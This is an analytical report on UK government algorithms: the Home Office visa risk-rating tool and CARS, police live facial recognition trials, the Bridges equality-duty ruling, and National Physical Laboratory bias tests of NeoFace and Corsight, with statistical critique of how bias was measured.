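The remedy is to take a random sample of applications, give them all the same checks and have officials decide them without seeing the rating. In the invented example, if the Home Office drew 400 applicants from each nationality and gave them all heavy checks, officials should refuse about 50 in each group. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about five percentage points, so the test would show that the 9.5-point gap in the refusal record came from the different checks.

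Once officials have decided the sampled applications, testers can look up the hidden ratings. If officials refuse 40% of red-rated applications and 8% of green ones without seeing the ratings, the tool is finding weaker applications. If the gap is larger in everyday decisions, the excess would be due to the different checks for each colour or to officials seeing the colour.

The Home Office had enough staff to run such a test. At Croydon's rate of 25 red decisions a day, 800 applications would have taken 32 days of one official's time, and the centre had about 34 such officials in January 2017. Under heavy checks, officials would have wrongly refused some eligible people who would normally have had light checks, about 18 in the green sample. The Home Office could have avoided this by deciding each application in the usual way and using the blind decision only as a test result.

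Under this method, officials would still see each applicant's nationality, and experienced ones might know which nationalities the tool rated red. Reviewers who had never used the tool would help with this, but their decisions would still be judgments, so the Home Office would also need to check whether the people it admitted kept to the rules.

### Whether officials follow a risk label

An experiment can isolate the effect of the colour rating. Officials receive comparable applications, with the same checks and daily target, and are randomly assigned to see the rating or not. Any difference in refusals beyond what chance would explain comes from seeing the rating. The inspectors instead relied on interviews, observation and samples of files.

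Some of the inspectors' findings suggest that officials followed the colour. When inspectors disputed decisions in 2017, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them. In 2019 a number of decision makers told inspectors that the Home Office relied too heavily on the tool and was "dumbing down" their role. A manager quoted in *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) said, "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue." The manager was praising the tool's replacement and exaggerated, since officials granted about half of red applications, but the remark is still hard to reconcile with the department's defence.

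In the child protection trial by Grimon and Mills, by contrast, staff usually consulted the score but did not investigate high-scoring children more often. However, those social workers decided as a team, whereas a single visa official decided each application and needed a manager's approval to grant one rated red. The trial therefore gives little reassurance about visas, but it shows that this kind of experiment is possible in a working public service.

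The Home Office could not safely assume that officials would correct the tool's errors. In the month it withdrew the tool, the Court of Appeal held in *Bridges* that a human check did not by itself satisfy the equality duty.

### What replaced the tool

From August 2020 staff sorted visit applications by hand, using four criteria: the applicant had recently travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries; the trip would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income; the applicant or a financial sponsor had been in work for two years; and the visit would last less than a month. Staff classed applications that met at least three criteria as "non-complex" and sent them to a junior official. A more senior official decided the rest, which staff classed as "complex". Nationality was not one of the criteria, though people from poorer countries would presumably find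 the income criterion harder to meet.

In October 2021, the Home Office used a ministerial authorisation to bring back a list of nationalities for closer examination. The next month it introduced a partly automated system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). A nationality could join the list because many of its nationals had claimed asylum in the UK, or because officials had often refused its nationals for deception, such as using false documents. Refusals for deception are better evidence than refusals of every kind, but officials find more false documents where they check more documents, so the feedback loop could continue in a weaker form.

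CARS may well catch real fraud. At Croydon, staff found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week among applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, notably more than before it was introduced. To know how well CARS chose those applications, the Home Office would also need to check a random sample of the applications it did not send for extra checks.

Neal examined the 41 profiles that the system used to send applications to the complex route, which together covered 21 nationalities. One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied at a particular centre for a six-month visit. The Home Office justified it by noting that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The profile included no instruction for officials to make any particular check.

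Applications classed as complex often took longer to decide. Of the visit applications it received worldwide on 1 November 2022, the Home Office decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. Yet according to the equality impact assessments that inspectors sampled, the impact on customer service should be "minimal".

Every profile had an equality impact assessment (EIA), and Neal judged the assessments generally very good. He concluded that, on balance, the Home Office was complying with equality law. But ten of the 45 assessments were overdue for review. Inspectors also read ten assessments closely and found that five cited Wikipedia for statistics. When they asked one manager how the centre made sure that the routing did not influence decisions, the manager replied that "a risk profile is in place, and there is an EIA", but an EIA can only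 identify that risk, not measure how often the routing influences decisions.

Inspectors also sampled 100 applications and found that CARS had routed 96 correctly. This showed that the system mostly followed its own rules, but it did not test whether those rules identified the right people. In 81 cases the inspectors found no evidence that the routing had influenced the decision. In the other 19 the official had noted taking the routing into account, but staff said this was a standard sentence they had to enter. These counts are weak evidence about confirmation bias, because officials may not realise or record that a label influenced them. Neal also found that the Home Office did not routinely check whether the routing was effective.

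CARS was still in use when inspectors returned in 2025. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that CARS classed 896,185 visit applications, or 21.2%, as complex between January 2024 and June 2025. The Home Office had also extended it to some student and family visas and was considering it for work visas. Inspectors agreed that it saved resources but noted that the routing affected how much scrutiny an application received. The profiles remained secret, and the Home Office has some reason for this, because applicants who knew the profiles could tailor their applications to avoid them.

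The profiles drew on asylum claims and refusals for deception but not on overstaying, because the Home Office's records of who had left the country were too unreliable. It had published no figures on departures since 2020. Of 100 overstayers whose files the inspectors sampled, 85 had claimed asylum, which gives some support for using asylum claims as a warning sign. Seven had previously visited the UK and left on time, a history that helps applicants avoid the complex route. The Home Office could still run a blind random sample, but without reliable departure records it could not find out how many of the visitors it admitted had overstayed.

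## 2016 to 2020: police trials on live crowds and the Bridges ruling

London's Metropolitan Police first scanned a crowd with live facial recognition in 2016, and South Wales Police followed in 2017. Both forces called their deployments trials and let university researchers watch, so their early use is far better documented than that of the Dutch model or the visa tool. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the force had breached the equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its software made more mistakes about some ethnic groups than others. The judgment gives public bodies a legal reason to test a tool before using it, though the judges did not specify how to test it.

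### Ten deployments in London

The Metropolitan Police deployed live facial recognition ten times between August 2016 and February 2019, including at two Notting Hill Carnivals and on several days in busy parts of London. The watchlists ranged from 42 to 2,401 faces. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six deployments. Pete Fussey observed the control rooms, briefings and street teams, while Daragh Murray led the legal analysis.

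In those six deployments the system raised 46 alerts. Three came before the street teams were in place and one concerned someone the system had already flagged that day, which left 42 for analysis. Officers compared the two images for each alert and rejected 16 as unconvincing. They found the other 26 credible and tried to stop those people, but lost four, usually in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight had been matched correctly to the watchlist and 14 had not.

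Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate, since only eight of the 42 alerts had proved correct. That figure counts 20 alerts as mistakes although nobody checked the identity of the people involved. Officers rejected 16 of those alerts, and the other four people got away. If the software had been right about all 20, 28 of the 42 alerts (67%) would have been correct. The real share of correct alerts is therefore between 19% and 67%, and probably nearer 19%, because officers rejected alerts when the two faces did not look alike to them.

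The evidence about the officers is firmer. They stopped people only when they believed the alert, and they were still wrong 14 times out of 22. With so few stops, the underlying error rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Even 40% is high for a check that is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Fussey and Murray also noticed that officers tended to presume they should intervene.

The deployments also revealed a problem with the watchlists. Staff built each entry by hand from several databases, sometimes cropping screenshots to get a photograph. The databases updated at different rates, so the system sometimes flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences, which would probably not have put them on the list. Testing the face-matching software would not have revealed this, but the force could have found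 it without filming anyone by checking a sample of entries against up-to-date records.

The Metropolitan Police saw a draft of the report and chose not to respond. According to Thompson, the force attacked the findings once they were public.

### The South Wales pilot

South Wales Police had outside evaluators because the Home Office required them as a condition of its funding. The force had applied for £1.95 million and committed £600,000 of its own. *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) covers the project from June 2017 to March 2018. The evaluators watched operators at work and compared the system's records with the logbooks in which operators noted whether each alert was right.

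The first big deployment, in the week of the Champions League football final in Cardiff, went badly. NEC, the vendor, had recommended a threshold of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, which proved too low. The force had also loaded images of very uneven quality, some from social media. Fifteen people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts. The software froze in dense crowds, and one alert arrived about 90 seconds late.

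The force then raised the threshold, restricted the watchlist to good custody photographs and reduced the number of faces the system analysed per second. In October 2017 it began switching to a newer NEC algorithm. The table shows the alerts at each event but, for events after the first, leaves out test alerts on police staff.

| Event | Algorithm | Alerts | Alerts that operators judged correct |
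|---|---|---|---|
| Champions League week | Old | 2,632 | 78 |
| Elvis festival in Porthcawl | Old | 18 | 11 |
| Anthony Joshua boxing match | Mostly old | 60 | 5 |
| Autumn rugby internationals | New | 91 | 13 |
| Kasabian concert | New | 7 | 3 |
| Six Nations rugby | New | 48 | 22 |

The share of alerts judged correct rose from 3% in the first row to 46% in the last. Davies and colleagues credit both the new algorithm and the operators' growing familiarity with the settings. But the old algorithm had reached 61% at the Elvis festival, with a small crowd, better photographs and a threshold of 0.60. So much changed between events that the table can't be used to isolate the new algorithm's contribution. The boxing match allowed a better comparison. There, a laptop ran the new algorithm on the same camera feeds as the old algorithm and repeatedly detected matches that the old algorithm had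 missed. However, staff moved the laptop between sites during the day.

The last column also makes the system look more accurate than it was, because "correct" means only that an operator agreed with the alert. Of the 22 alerts that operators accepted at the Six Nations matches, five led to arrests and seven to stops of the wrong person. The outcomes of the other ten were unclear or missing. Operators were therefore wrong in seven of the 12 cases with a known outcome, a similar rate to London, where officers were wrong in 14 of 22 stops.

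The force had built a proper test into the pilot by loading a "blue" list of its own staff alongside the real watchlists. This might have given a true positive rate, but operators recorded no decision on 157 of the 367 blue alerts in the Champions League week. Recording got worse at later events, and the evaluators dropped the blue list from their analysis.

Davies and colleagues also ran a small field trial in which volunteers walked past the cameras at different angles and speeds, some wearing hats, scarves or glasses. The system recognised them at least 76% of the time. The evaluators had too little money to test the effects of ethnicity, weather or low light. They suspected that these factors would change the results and recommended further tests.

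The pilot produced some evidence of benefit. At the Kasabian concert, police arrested one suspected pickpocket and had two other suspects removed, and by the next day nobody had reported a missing phone. Earlier concerts had each led to more than 20 such reports. The cameras may well have deterred thieves, but this was a single concert, and police had other ways of spotting pickpockets there. Davies and colleagues concluded that the technology could identify people police would otherwise have missed, but found no conclusive evidence that it increased detections overall or reduced reoffending.

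Computer Weekly reports that two academics, Yeung and Li, later judged this too thin a basis for claiming that the South Wales trials had succeeded. They also criticised an evaluation of the London trials, saying it offered no concrete evidence for its claim that live facial recognition would make London safer.

### Operations with measurements attached

The Metropolitan Police had a plan for measuring how well the software recognised faces. Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan and no markers of success for the other stated purpose, which was to find out whether the technology was a useful policing tactic. For example, the force said that the deployments would reassure local communities, but apparently did not measure whether they had. It based its "community impact assessments" on police statistics and intelligence and did not consult residents.

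One way to tell an experiment from an operation is to ask what result would have ended it. The police side of the London deployments had no criteria for success, so it could hardly fail. The Biometrics Commissioner, who advised on police use of such technology, told members of parliament in 2019 that police tend to see a trial as trying something out before using it operationally. The commissioner thought a trial should end in an evidence-based decision about whether to go forward.

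Combining research with policing also caused problems during the London deployments. A researcher should conclude that someone who avoids the cameras does not want to take part, but a police officer may find this suspicious. Officers stopped some people who had avoided the cameras.

The force had alternatives. German authorities tested face matching in Berlin with a watchlist of volunteers, and the US government had run trials in live conditions in which no police responded to the matches. The Metropolitan Police held a volunteers-only test in April 2019, after all ten public deployments. Its staff said the test taught them little about operational policing, and a test on volunteers indeed cannot show how officers treat a suspect or whether a watchlist is up to date. But the force could have used volunteers to measure how often the software was wrong before trying it on the public. The London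 Policing Ethics Panel, an independent advisory group, had made the same argument in July 2018.

The South Wales deployments had a stronger evaluation but were also police operations. Officers arrested people, and the force kept deploying the system after the evaluation ended.

### The claim and the two judgments

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the legal challenge with support from the campaign group Liberty. Bridges was not on any watchlist, but he had twice been near the cameras. The first time was on a busy shopping street in December 2017, when the system raised ten alerts, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. The second was outside a defence exhibition in March 2018, when the system raised one correct alert and no false ones. South Wales Police did not dispute that the cameras had captured Bridges's face.

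The Divisional Court, part of the High Court, dismissed the claim on every ground in September 2019. The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that decision in part. Its press summary, *The Queen (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), explains its ruling on each of the five grounds of appeal.

Bridges won first on privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the police to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". The judges held that neither legislation nor the force's own policies gave clear guidance on where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist, which left officers too much discretion. A year earlier, Fussey and Murray had warned that a court might well find the London deployments unlawful because they lacked a clear legal basis. The Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers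 report on police's use* also included a response to the London Policing Ethics Panel acknowledging that no specific legal framework existed.

The second successful ground followed from the first. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that it was not infringing Article 8. The third successful ground concerned the equality duty.

Bridges lost the argument that the cameras were a disproportionate intrusion. The judges weighed the system's actual and anticipated benefits against its effect on Bridges, and found the benefits potentially great and the effect minor. The force therefore did not need to have measured the benefits to win on this point. The effect on someone whom officers had wrongly stopped might have weighed more. The remaining ground, about a data protection policy document, also failed.

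### What the equality duty required

South Wales Police had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, before the main deployments, and had not written another. In written argument, Bridges's lawyers said that the assessment considered only direct discrimination and ignored the possibility that the software was less accurate for some groups. At the hearing they focused on the force's continuing failure to investigate that possibility.

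The Divisional Court had found "an air of unreality" about this complaint. The Court of Appeal thought that it raised a serious issue of public concern. The judges started from principles that an earlier Court of Appeal had summarised in *Bracking* (2013), a case against the Department for Work and Pensions:

- A public body must fulfil the duty before and at the time when it considers a policy.
- It must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind, and cannot simply tick boxes.
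- It cannot delegate the duty.
- The duty is a continuing one.
- If the body does not have the relevant material, it must acquire it, which will often mean consulting the groups affected.
- If the body has rigorously considered the effect on equality, it may decide for itself how much weight to give to that effect.

The fifth principle comes closest to a requirement to test. The judges added that the duty requires a public body to take reasonable steps to find out how a policy could affect people of different races or sexes, but does not require the impossible.

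All sides agreed that the duty concerns process, not outcome. The judges said this did not make it less important, because a good process tends to produce better-informed decisions and helps the public hold authorities to account. They traced the duty to the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, which found institutional racism. Parliament responded by requiring authorities to consider the racial effects of their policies in advance, rather than waiting for someone to prove discrimination. A policy that looks neutral to its writers can still burden one group more than others.

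The judges therefore rejected the force's simplest defence, that nobody had shown the software to be biased. They accepted that there was no such evidence, but said that relying on its absence would "put the cart before the horse". The duty was meant to make the force look for relevant information it might otherwise miss.

The force also relied on its human check, under which no officer would approach anyone until at least two people, one of them a police officer, had decided to act on an alert. The judges rejected this argument for three reasons. First, a check on individual alerts was irrelevant to whether the force had followed the right process. Second, people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about identification evidence. Third, the check did not address the complaint that the force had no information of its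 own about possible bias. The London and Six Nations stops support the second reason, since officers there had accepted wrong matches more often than correct ones.

The force next argued that it could not get the information. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, said that facial recognition systems can be biased when some groups are under-represented in their training data. NEC would not disclose its training data. Paul Roberts, an employee of an NEC subsidiary, said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the details were commercially sensitive. Jain replied that this description was not enough to rule out bias.

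The judges did not decide which expert was right. They noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer the lawsuit, and had never checked for bias itself or commissioned an independent check. NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but the force still had to meet its own duty even if a supplier refused to share information.

The argument about training data made the problem look harder than it was. Software trained on a balanced set of faces can still have unequal error rates, so even full disclosure of the data would not have shown whether the software was biased. A laboratory test of the finished software can measure those rates without the training data, and Science & Technology in Policing reports that both forces later ran such tests with the National Physical Laboratory.

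The Divisional Court had accepted that the force could keep reviewing the matter as the trial went on. The Court of Appeal held that the duty is the same for a trial, and that gathering relevant information before or during one is, if anything, more important. A force therefore cannot justify a lack of preparation by calling a deployment a trial.

### What 290 alerts could not show

Dominic Edgell, a South Wales Police constable, reviewed the deployments from after the Champions League final to June 2018. The system had raised 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 false. Edgell recorded 98% of the people who triggered correct alerts, and 98.5% of those who triggered false ones, as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias.

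These percentages describe only the people who triggered alerts. To check for bias, Edgell needed a false positive rate for each group, which meant knowing how many people from each group had walked past. The system found no match for almost everyone and deleted their data immediately, and nobody had counted the crowd by ethnicity.

The 98.5% figure amounts to 205 of the 208 false alerts, which leaves three people from other groups. If all three were Black and 100,000 white people walked past, the result depends on the number of Black passers-by, as the table shows.

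| Black passers-by | False alert rate, white | False alert rate, Black |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.205% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.205% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.205% | 0.1% |

Edgell's figures are consistent with all three rows. In the second, a Black passer-by is about one and a half times as likely as a white one to trigger a false alert, even though nearly all the false alerts are on white people. In the third, a Black passer-by is half as likely as a white one to trigger a false alert. The Court of Appeal made the same point when it observed that the force would need to know who had passed the cameras without triggering an alert.

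The share of alerts that are false can be a misleading measure of bias. It was 82% for women and 66% for men, but the system raised 124 false alerts on men and only 84 on women. If equal numbers of each walked past, men were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The share may have been higher for women because fewer wanted women walked by. Edgell noted that many of the false alerts on women matched just two people on the watchlist, whose faces were of a generic kind that the vendor calls a "lamb". That may explain the errors, but it does not show that the software treated men and women equally.

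Even the number of alerts for each ethnic group is in some doubt. Edgell's percentages imply that only about five of the 290 alerts were on people who were not "white north European". Davies and colleagues counted 17 people from Black or minority ethnic backgrounds among the matches, although their period was shorter and excluded the Champions League. The two counts may have classified people differently or included different alerts. With so few cases, a difference of a dozen would greatly change the estimated rate for minorities but barely affect the rate for white people.

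The force could have estimated the missing numbers by having observers count the crowd, without keeping anyone's biometric data. But three false alerts would still have been too few to compare groups reliably. The force would have needed about 39,000 passers-by in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.3% from one of 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level.

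The make-up of the watchlist can also distort comparisons of false alerts between groups. Fussey and Murray cite tests by the US standards institute, NIST, in which software was more likely to confuse two people from the same demographic group than two people from different ones. If a watchlist is mostly white, Black passers-by have fewer similar faces to match and may trigger few false alerts. The same software could wrongly flag many more of them with a different watchlist. Davies and colleagues likewise warned that the make-up of the watchlists might explain why they had seen no overt racial discrimination. Researchers also cannot tell from alerts whether the system has a lower true positive rate for one group, and a laboratory test avoids both problems.

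Newer software raises far fewer false alerts, but some of the figures needed to assess it are still missing. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) announced a report on the year to September 2025, when deployments led to 962 arrests. According to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the system scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts, eight of them involving Black people. The force said the sample was very small and any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant.

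How surprising eight out of ten is depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, chance alone would produce at least eight such alerts out of ten about once in 18 times. If a fifth were, it would do so less than once in 10,000 times. This calculation treats each false alert as independent and ignores the make-up of the watchlist, so it does not prove that the software was biased. But the small number of alerts alone does not justify dismissing the imbalance.

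### The case for the Divisional Court

The Divisional Court's view was more reasonable than its phrase about unreality suggests. It said that in April 2017 the force had no specific reason to think that NeoFace, the software it had licensed from NEC, was more reliable for some groups than others. Jain had said only that such systems can be biased and that the force could not easily confirm whether this one was. The court replied that the opposite was also true. It regarded the complaint that the force should have looked for bias as speculation.

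Facial recognition products varied greatly, as Fussey and Murray stress, so a fault in one was weak evidence of a fault in another. If the possibility of bias always triggered an investigation, public bodies could spend a lot of time and money on remote risks. The officer's check, though unreliable, also gave some protection to people whom the software had wrongly flagged.

The two courts disagreed about when a public body has to start checking a tool for problems. The Divisional Court held that the body needed some reason to suspect a problem with the particular tool. But a force that runs no tests is unlikely to find such a reason, so a force that knows less about its tool has less duty to check it. Variation between products is also a reason to test, because a force cannot rely on reassuring results for somebody else's software. By September 2018, a year before the Divisional Court ruled,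 the evaluators of this pilot had already said that they suspected its results would differ under conditions they had not tested, including ethnicity.

The Court of Appeal's approach is better for a tool that scans hundreds of thousands of faces and can lead to arrests. The word "reasonable" limits the burden for less consequential tools, but it leaves public bodies to work out how much investigation is enough.

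### What the ruling leaves to the deployer

The judges did not find that the software was biased. They prescribed no particular test and set no limit on error rates or on differences between groups. The parties agreed that a declaration was the only remedy needed, so the judges declared that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully but did not order the force to stop using facial recognition. The force did not seek to appeal.

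The judges in Bridges said they hoped that every force planning to use this "novel and controversial technology" would do everything reasonable to make sure that its software had no racial or gender bias. They gave no guidance on how many people a test should include or how small a difference between groups it should be able to detect. A force could run a test with 20 volunteers, find no significant difference and believe that it had complied with the public sector equality duty. A court might disagree, since the duty requires rigour.

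The ruling also does little to improve officers' checks of the software's alerts. Fussey, Davies and Innes argue in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, which draws on both police trials, that officers' discretion affects what the technology can do, and that this discretion itself depends on circumstances. If so, a force would need to measure the software's errors by ethnic group and also find out whether officers reject false alerts equally often for every group, because an officer who is worse at telling apart strangers of another race could add a bias that the software does not have. The judges recognised that officers make mistakes, but they criticised the force for failing to investigate the software.

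Because the duty concerns process, a force that finds a difference between groups can still decide to go ahead. Under the last of the *Bracking* principles, the force decides how much weight to give the finding, provided the force has considered it properly. But the ban on indirect discrimination applies separately, so the force might still have to justify using the software.

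## 2021 to 2023: the first independent laboratory test of police facial recognition

In August 2021, a year after the Court of Appeal's ruling in *Bridges*, the Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding to test its facial recognition software for accuracy and bias. South Wales Police used the same software, NEC's NeoFace, and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested it for both forces. In spring 2023, NPL reported that NeoFace had improved greatly and seldom flagged the wrong person at its default threshold. NPL also called the software equitable at that threshold, meaning it treated demographic groups broadly alike. For false alerts, that conclusion was based on only seven people whom the software had wrongly flagged.

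### Known faces in a real crowd

South Wales Police had been unable to work out error rates for each ethnic group because nobody knew who had walked past its cameras. NPL avoided this problem by supplying some of the crowd itself. Mansfield reports that NPL recruited 405 participants, mostly through agencies for film extras, along with police cadets aged 12 to 18. They joined the crowds at five police deployments in July and August 2022, three on Oxford Street, one at Piccadilly Circus and one in Cardiff. Each participant walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned the barcode on their badge after each walk. NPL therefore knew who had walked past, and when, for about 4,000 passes. It ran the recorded video through NeoFace that autumn.

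To measure false alerts, NPL also needed photographs of other people whom the software might confuse with the participants. The Metropolitan Police provided about 178,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 in each of six groups (Asian, Black and white men and women). This balance avoided the distortion that a mostly white watchlist can cause.

NPL then replayed the video with two different watchlists. The first held only the custody photographs, so any match to a participant was a mistake, and NPL used these mistakes to calculate the false positive rate. The second also included the participants' own photographs, so every pass should have produced a correct match, and the share that did gave the true positive rate. NPL ignored alerts on ordinary passers-by because it could not tell whether those alerts were correct.

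NPL used a watchlist of 178,000 images, about 20 times larger than any the police had used, to get enough false alerts to compare groups. At the default threshold, it recorded 12 false alerts in 4,000 passes, a rate of 0.30%. An ordinary list of 10,000 images would probably have produced one at most. To estimate the rate for a list of that size, NPL assumed that false alerts rise in proportion to the number of images. Dividing 0.30% by 17.8 gives about 0.017%, or about one passer-by in 6,000.

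### Results at each threshold

The table gives false positive rates for the full list of 178,000 images. The last column counts people rather than alerts, since the software flagged some participants more than once.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | People wrongly flagged (Black / Asian / white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 (1 / 0 / 0) |
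| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 6 (4 / 2 / 0) |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 7 (3 / 4 / 0) |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 15 (11 / 4 / 0) |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 33 (22 / 8 / 3) |

NPL tested the software twice at the default threshold of 0.60, using different face detection settings, because those settings also affect how many people it recognises. The headline figure of 89% comes from the looser settings, which NPL chose by trying them on the same footage, so it may be slightly too high.

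At a match threshold of 0.56, two-thirds of the people wrongly flagged were Black, although Black participants made only 29% of the passes past the cameras. An imbalance this large would very rarely occur by chance. NPL recommended that police forces use a threshold of 0.60 or higher where they could.

The software also recognised Black women less often than other participants, at 83% against 90%. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.051. This was just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so NPL reported the gap as not significant. The data are consistent with anything from no gap to one of about 14 percentage points. However, NPL singled out Black women because they had the lowest rate of the six groups, and the lowest of six rates will often be well below the others by chance.

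The software had a clearer problem with shorter people. On the most crowded day, it recognised 77% of participants shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. A police force might fix this by moving the camera, but a test on still photographs would not have revealed the problem.

NPL also tested still photographs, including some from officers' phones, and NeoFace listed the right person as the top candidate every time. Science & Technology in Policing summarised this as no demographic variation in performance. But participants had posed for both sets of photographs within a day or two, and NPL did not count wrong candidates as errors. NPL found that most of the highest-scoring wrong candidates came from searches for Black participants.

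### When "not significant" counts as fair

Under NPL's criteria, a system was equitable if there was no difference between groups, if the difference was not statistically significant, or if it was too small to matter in practice. The second criterion makes it easier for software to pass when a tester recruits fewer people, because in a small test even a large difference could easily be due to chance.

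At a threshold of 0.56, for example, NeoFace wrongly flagged 22 of 111 Black participants (20%) and three of 170 white ones (2%). If NPL had recruited a tenth as many people, 11 Black and 17 white, the same rates would have meant two Black participants flagged and probably no white ones. Even if ethnicity made no difference, two people picked at random from those 28 would both be Black about 15% of the time. The difference would therefore not have been statistically significant, and NeoFace would have passed at a threshold where NPL's actual test found bias.

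A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose the software would wrongly flag 3% of Black people and 1% of white people over ten walks. A test with 111 Black and 170 white participants would have at most about a one in five chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would require about 770 people in each group. Mansfield calls the number of participants sufficient but does not state the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. Without that figure, a police force cannot tell whether "not significant" means that the groups had similar error rates or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

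At the default threshold with the looser settings, the seven people wrongly flagged were four Asian and three Black participants, all aged 21 to 30. Three Black participants out of seven is unremarkable on its own. But white participants made 45% of the passes, and if ethnicity made no difference, none of the seven would be white only about once in 65 times. This comparison is weakened by the fact that the pattern was picked out after the results were in, and counting repeat alerts could change the result. Still, it is hard to read these seven cases as evidence of equal treatment. The age pattern is even less likely to arise by chance. All seven people would fall in the same one of NPL's four age groups only about once in 4,000 times, yet NPL called the false positive rate equitable by age as well.

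NPL's third criterion, whether a difference matters in practice, is a better one. NPL used the still photographs to estimate false positive rates for a 10,000-image watchlist with the ethnic mix of the Metropolitan Police's arrests. At a match threshold of 0.60, the rate was about one in 4,500 for Black men, Black women and Asian men, and below one in 10,000 for the other three groups. If 10,000 Black men walked past in a day, the software would wrongly flag about two of them. For 10,000 white men, it would wrongly flag fewer than one. Many people would accept that difference if officers handled the alerts well, and others would not. A deployer can at least argue about it openly when its size is known, which a significance test does not show.

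### What zero errors can show

The Metropolitan Police now uses a threshold of 0.64, at which NPL saw no false alerts. When a test finds no errors among n people, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 3/n on the true error rate. If the software would wrongly flag a share p of people, the chance of seeing no errors among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and it is lower still at higher rates.

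The limit for the 111 Black participants is 3/111, so the software might wrongly flag up to 2.7% of Black people over ten walks against the full list, or about one in 660 with a list of 10,000. The true rate is probably far lower, since false alerts were falling steeply between thresholds of 0.56 and 0.62, but the absence of errors among 111 people is not enough by itself to establish that.

If the software misidentifies a face once, it will probably do so again, and both false alerts at 0.62 came from the same person. Putting all 4,000 passes into the formula instead would give a limit of 0.075%, but would wrongly assume that the passes are independent.

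### What the police and their critics made of the study

The Metropolitan Police said that NPL's findings had given it the confidence to resume live facial recognition after a pause, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. The police's own summary accurately said that the differences between groups were not statistically significant at some settings.

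The study addressed one criticism made the year before in *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022), that the Metropolitan Police had published no evaluation of racial or gender bias before its live trials. The audit covered the early live deployments in London and South Wales and a later South Wales trial of face matching on officers' phones. It found that all three fell below minimum ethical and legal standards, partly for that reason and partly because of failings that no laboratory test could address, such as weak independent oversight and no clear redress for people harmed. Radiya-Dixit also warned that even a good result on the audit would not by itself justify using the technology.

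The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which published the audit, welcomed NPL's work but objected that it came after many deployments. In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the centre pointed out that the London trials of 2016 to 2019 had used a threshold of 0.55, and inferred from NPL's findings that the software would have performed worse for Black people. The objection about timing is sound, but the inference is weaker because NPL tested a newer version of NeoFace, and a threshold of 0.55 may not mean the same thing in both versions.

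The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) said wrongly flagging one person in 6,000 was nothing to boast about when cameras scan tens of thousands of people a day. At that rate, the busiest day in NPL's test, with 38,000 passers-by, would have produced about six false alerts. The group also said the study confirmed significant race and sex biases. NPL did find a significant difference by ethnicity at low thresholds, but false positives fell almost equally on men and women.

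In August 2025, before the Notting Hill Carnival, Pete Fussey, who had observed the London trials, disputed the Metropolitan Police's claims about the absence of bias. He said they went beyond NPL's evidence, which rested on "just seven false matches". Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* also reports his complaint that NPL had not assessed false matches at 0.64. NPL had tested that threshold and found none. It had also recorded 12 false alerts involving seven people, rather than seven false matches, but Fussey's main point, that the force claimed more than the evidence supported, holds. The force called the technology "reliable and effective" and said that in 2024 only one in more than 33,000 potential matches had proved wrong. That figure combines all groups, so it doesn't show whether error rates differed between them.

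### Corsight on the same footage

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory published a test of a rival system, Corsight's Apollo 4, which Essex Police had used since August 2024. The laboratory ran the 2022 footage through Apollo 4, with 401 of the participants and about 180,000 custody photographs. Essex Police set the threshold at 55 on Corsight's scoring scale.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False alerts | People wrongly flagged | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white |
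|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 27 | 3.52% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 10 | 1.71% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 3 | 0.54% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 | 0.18% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

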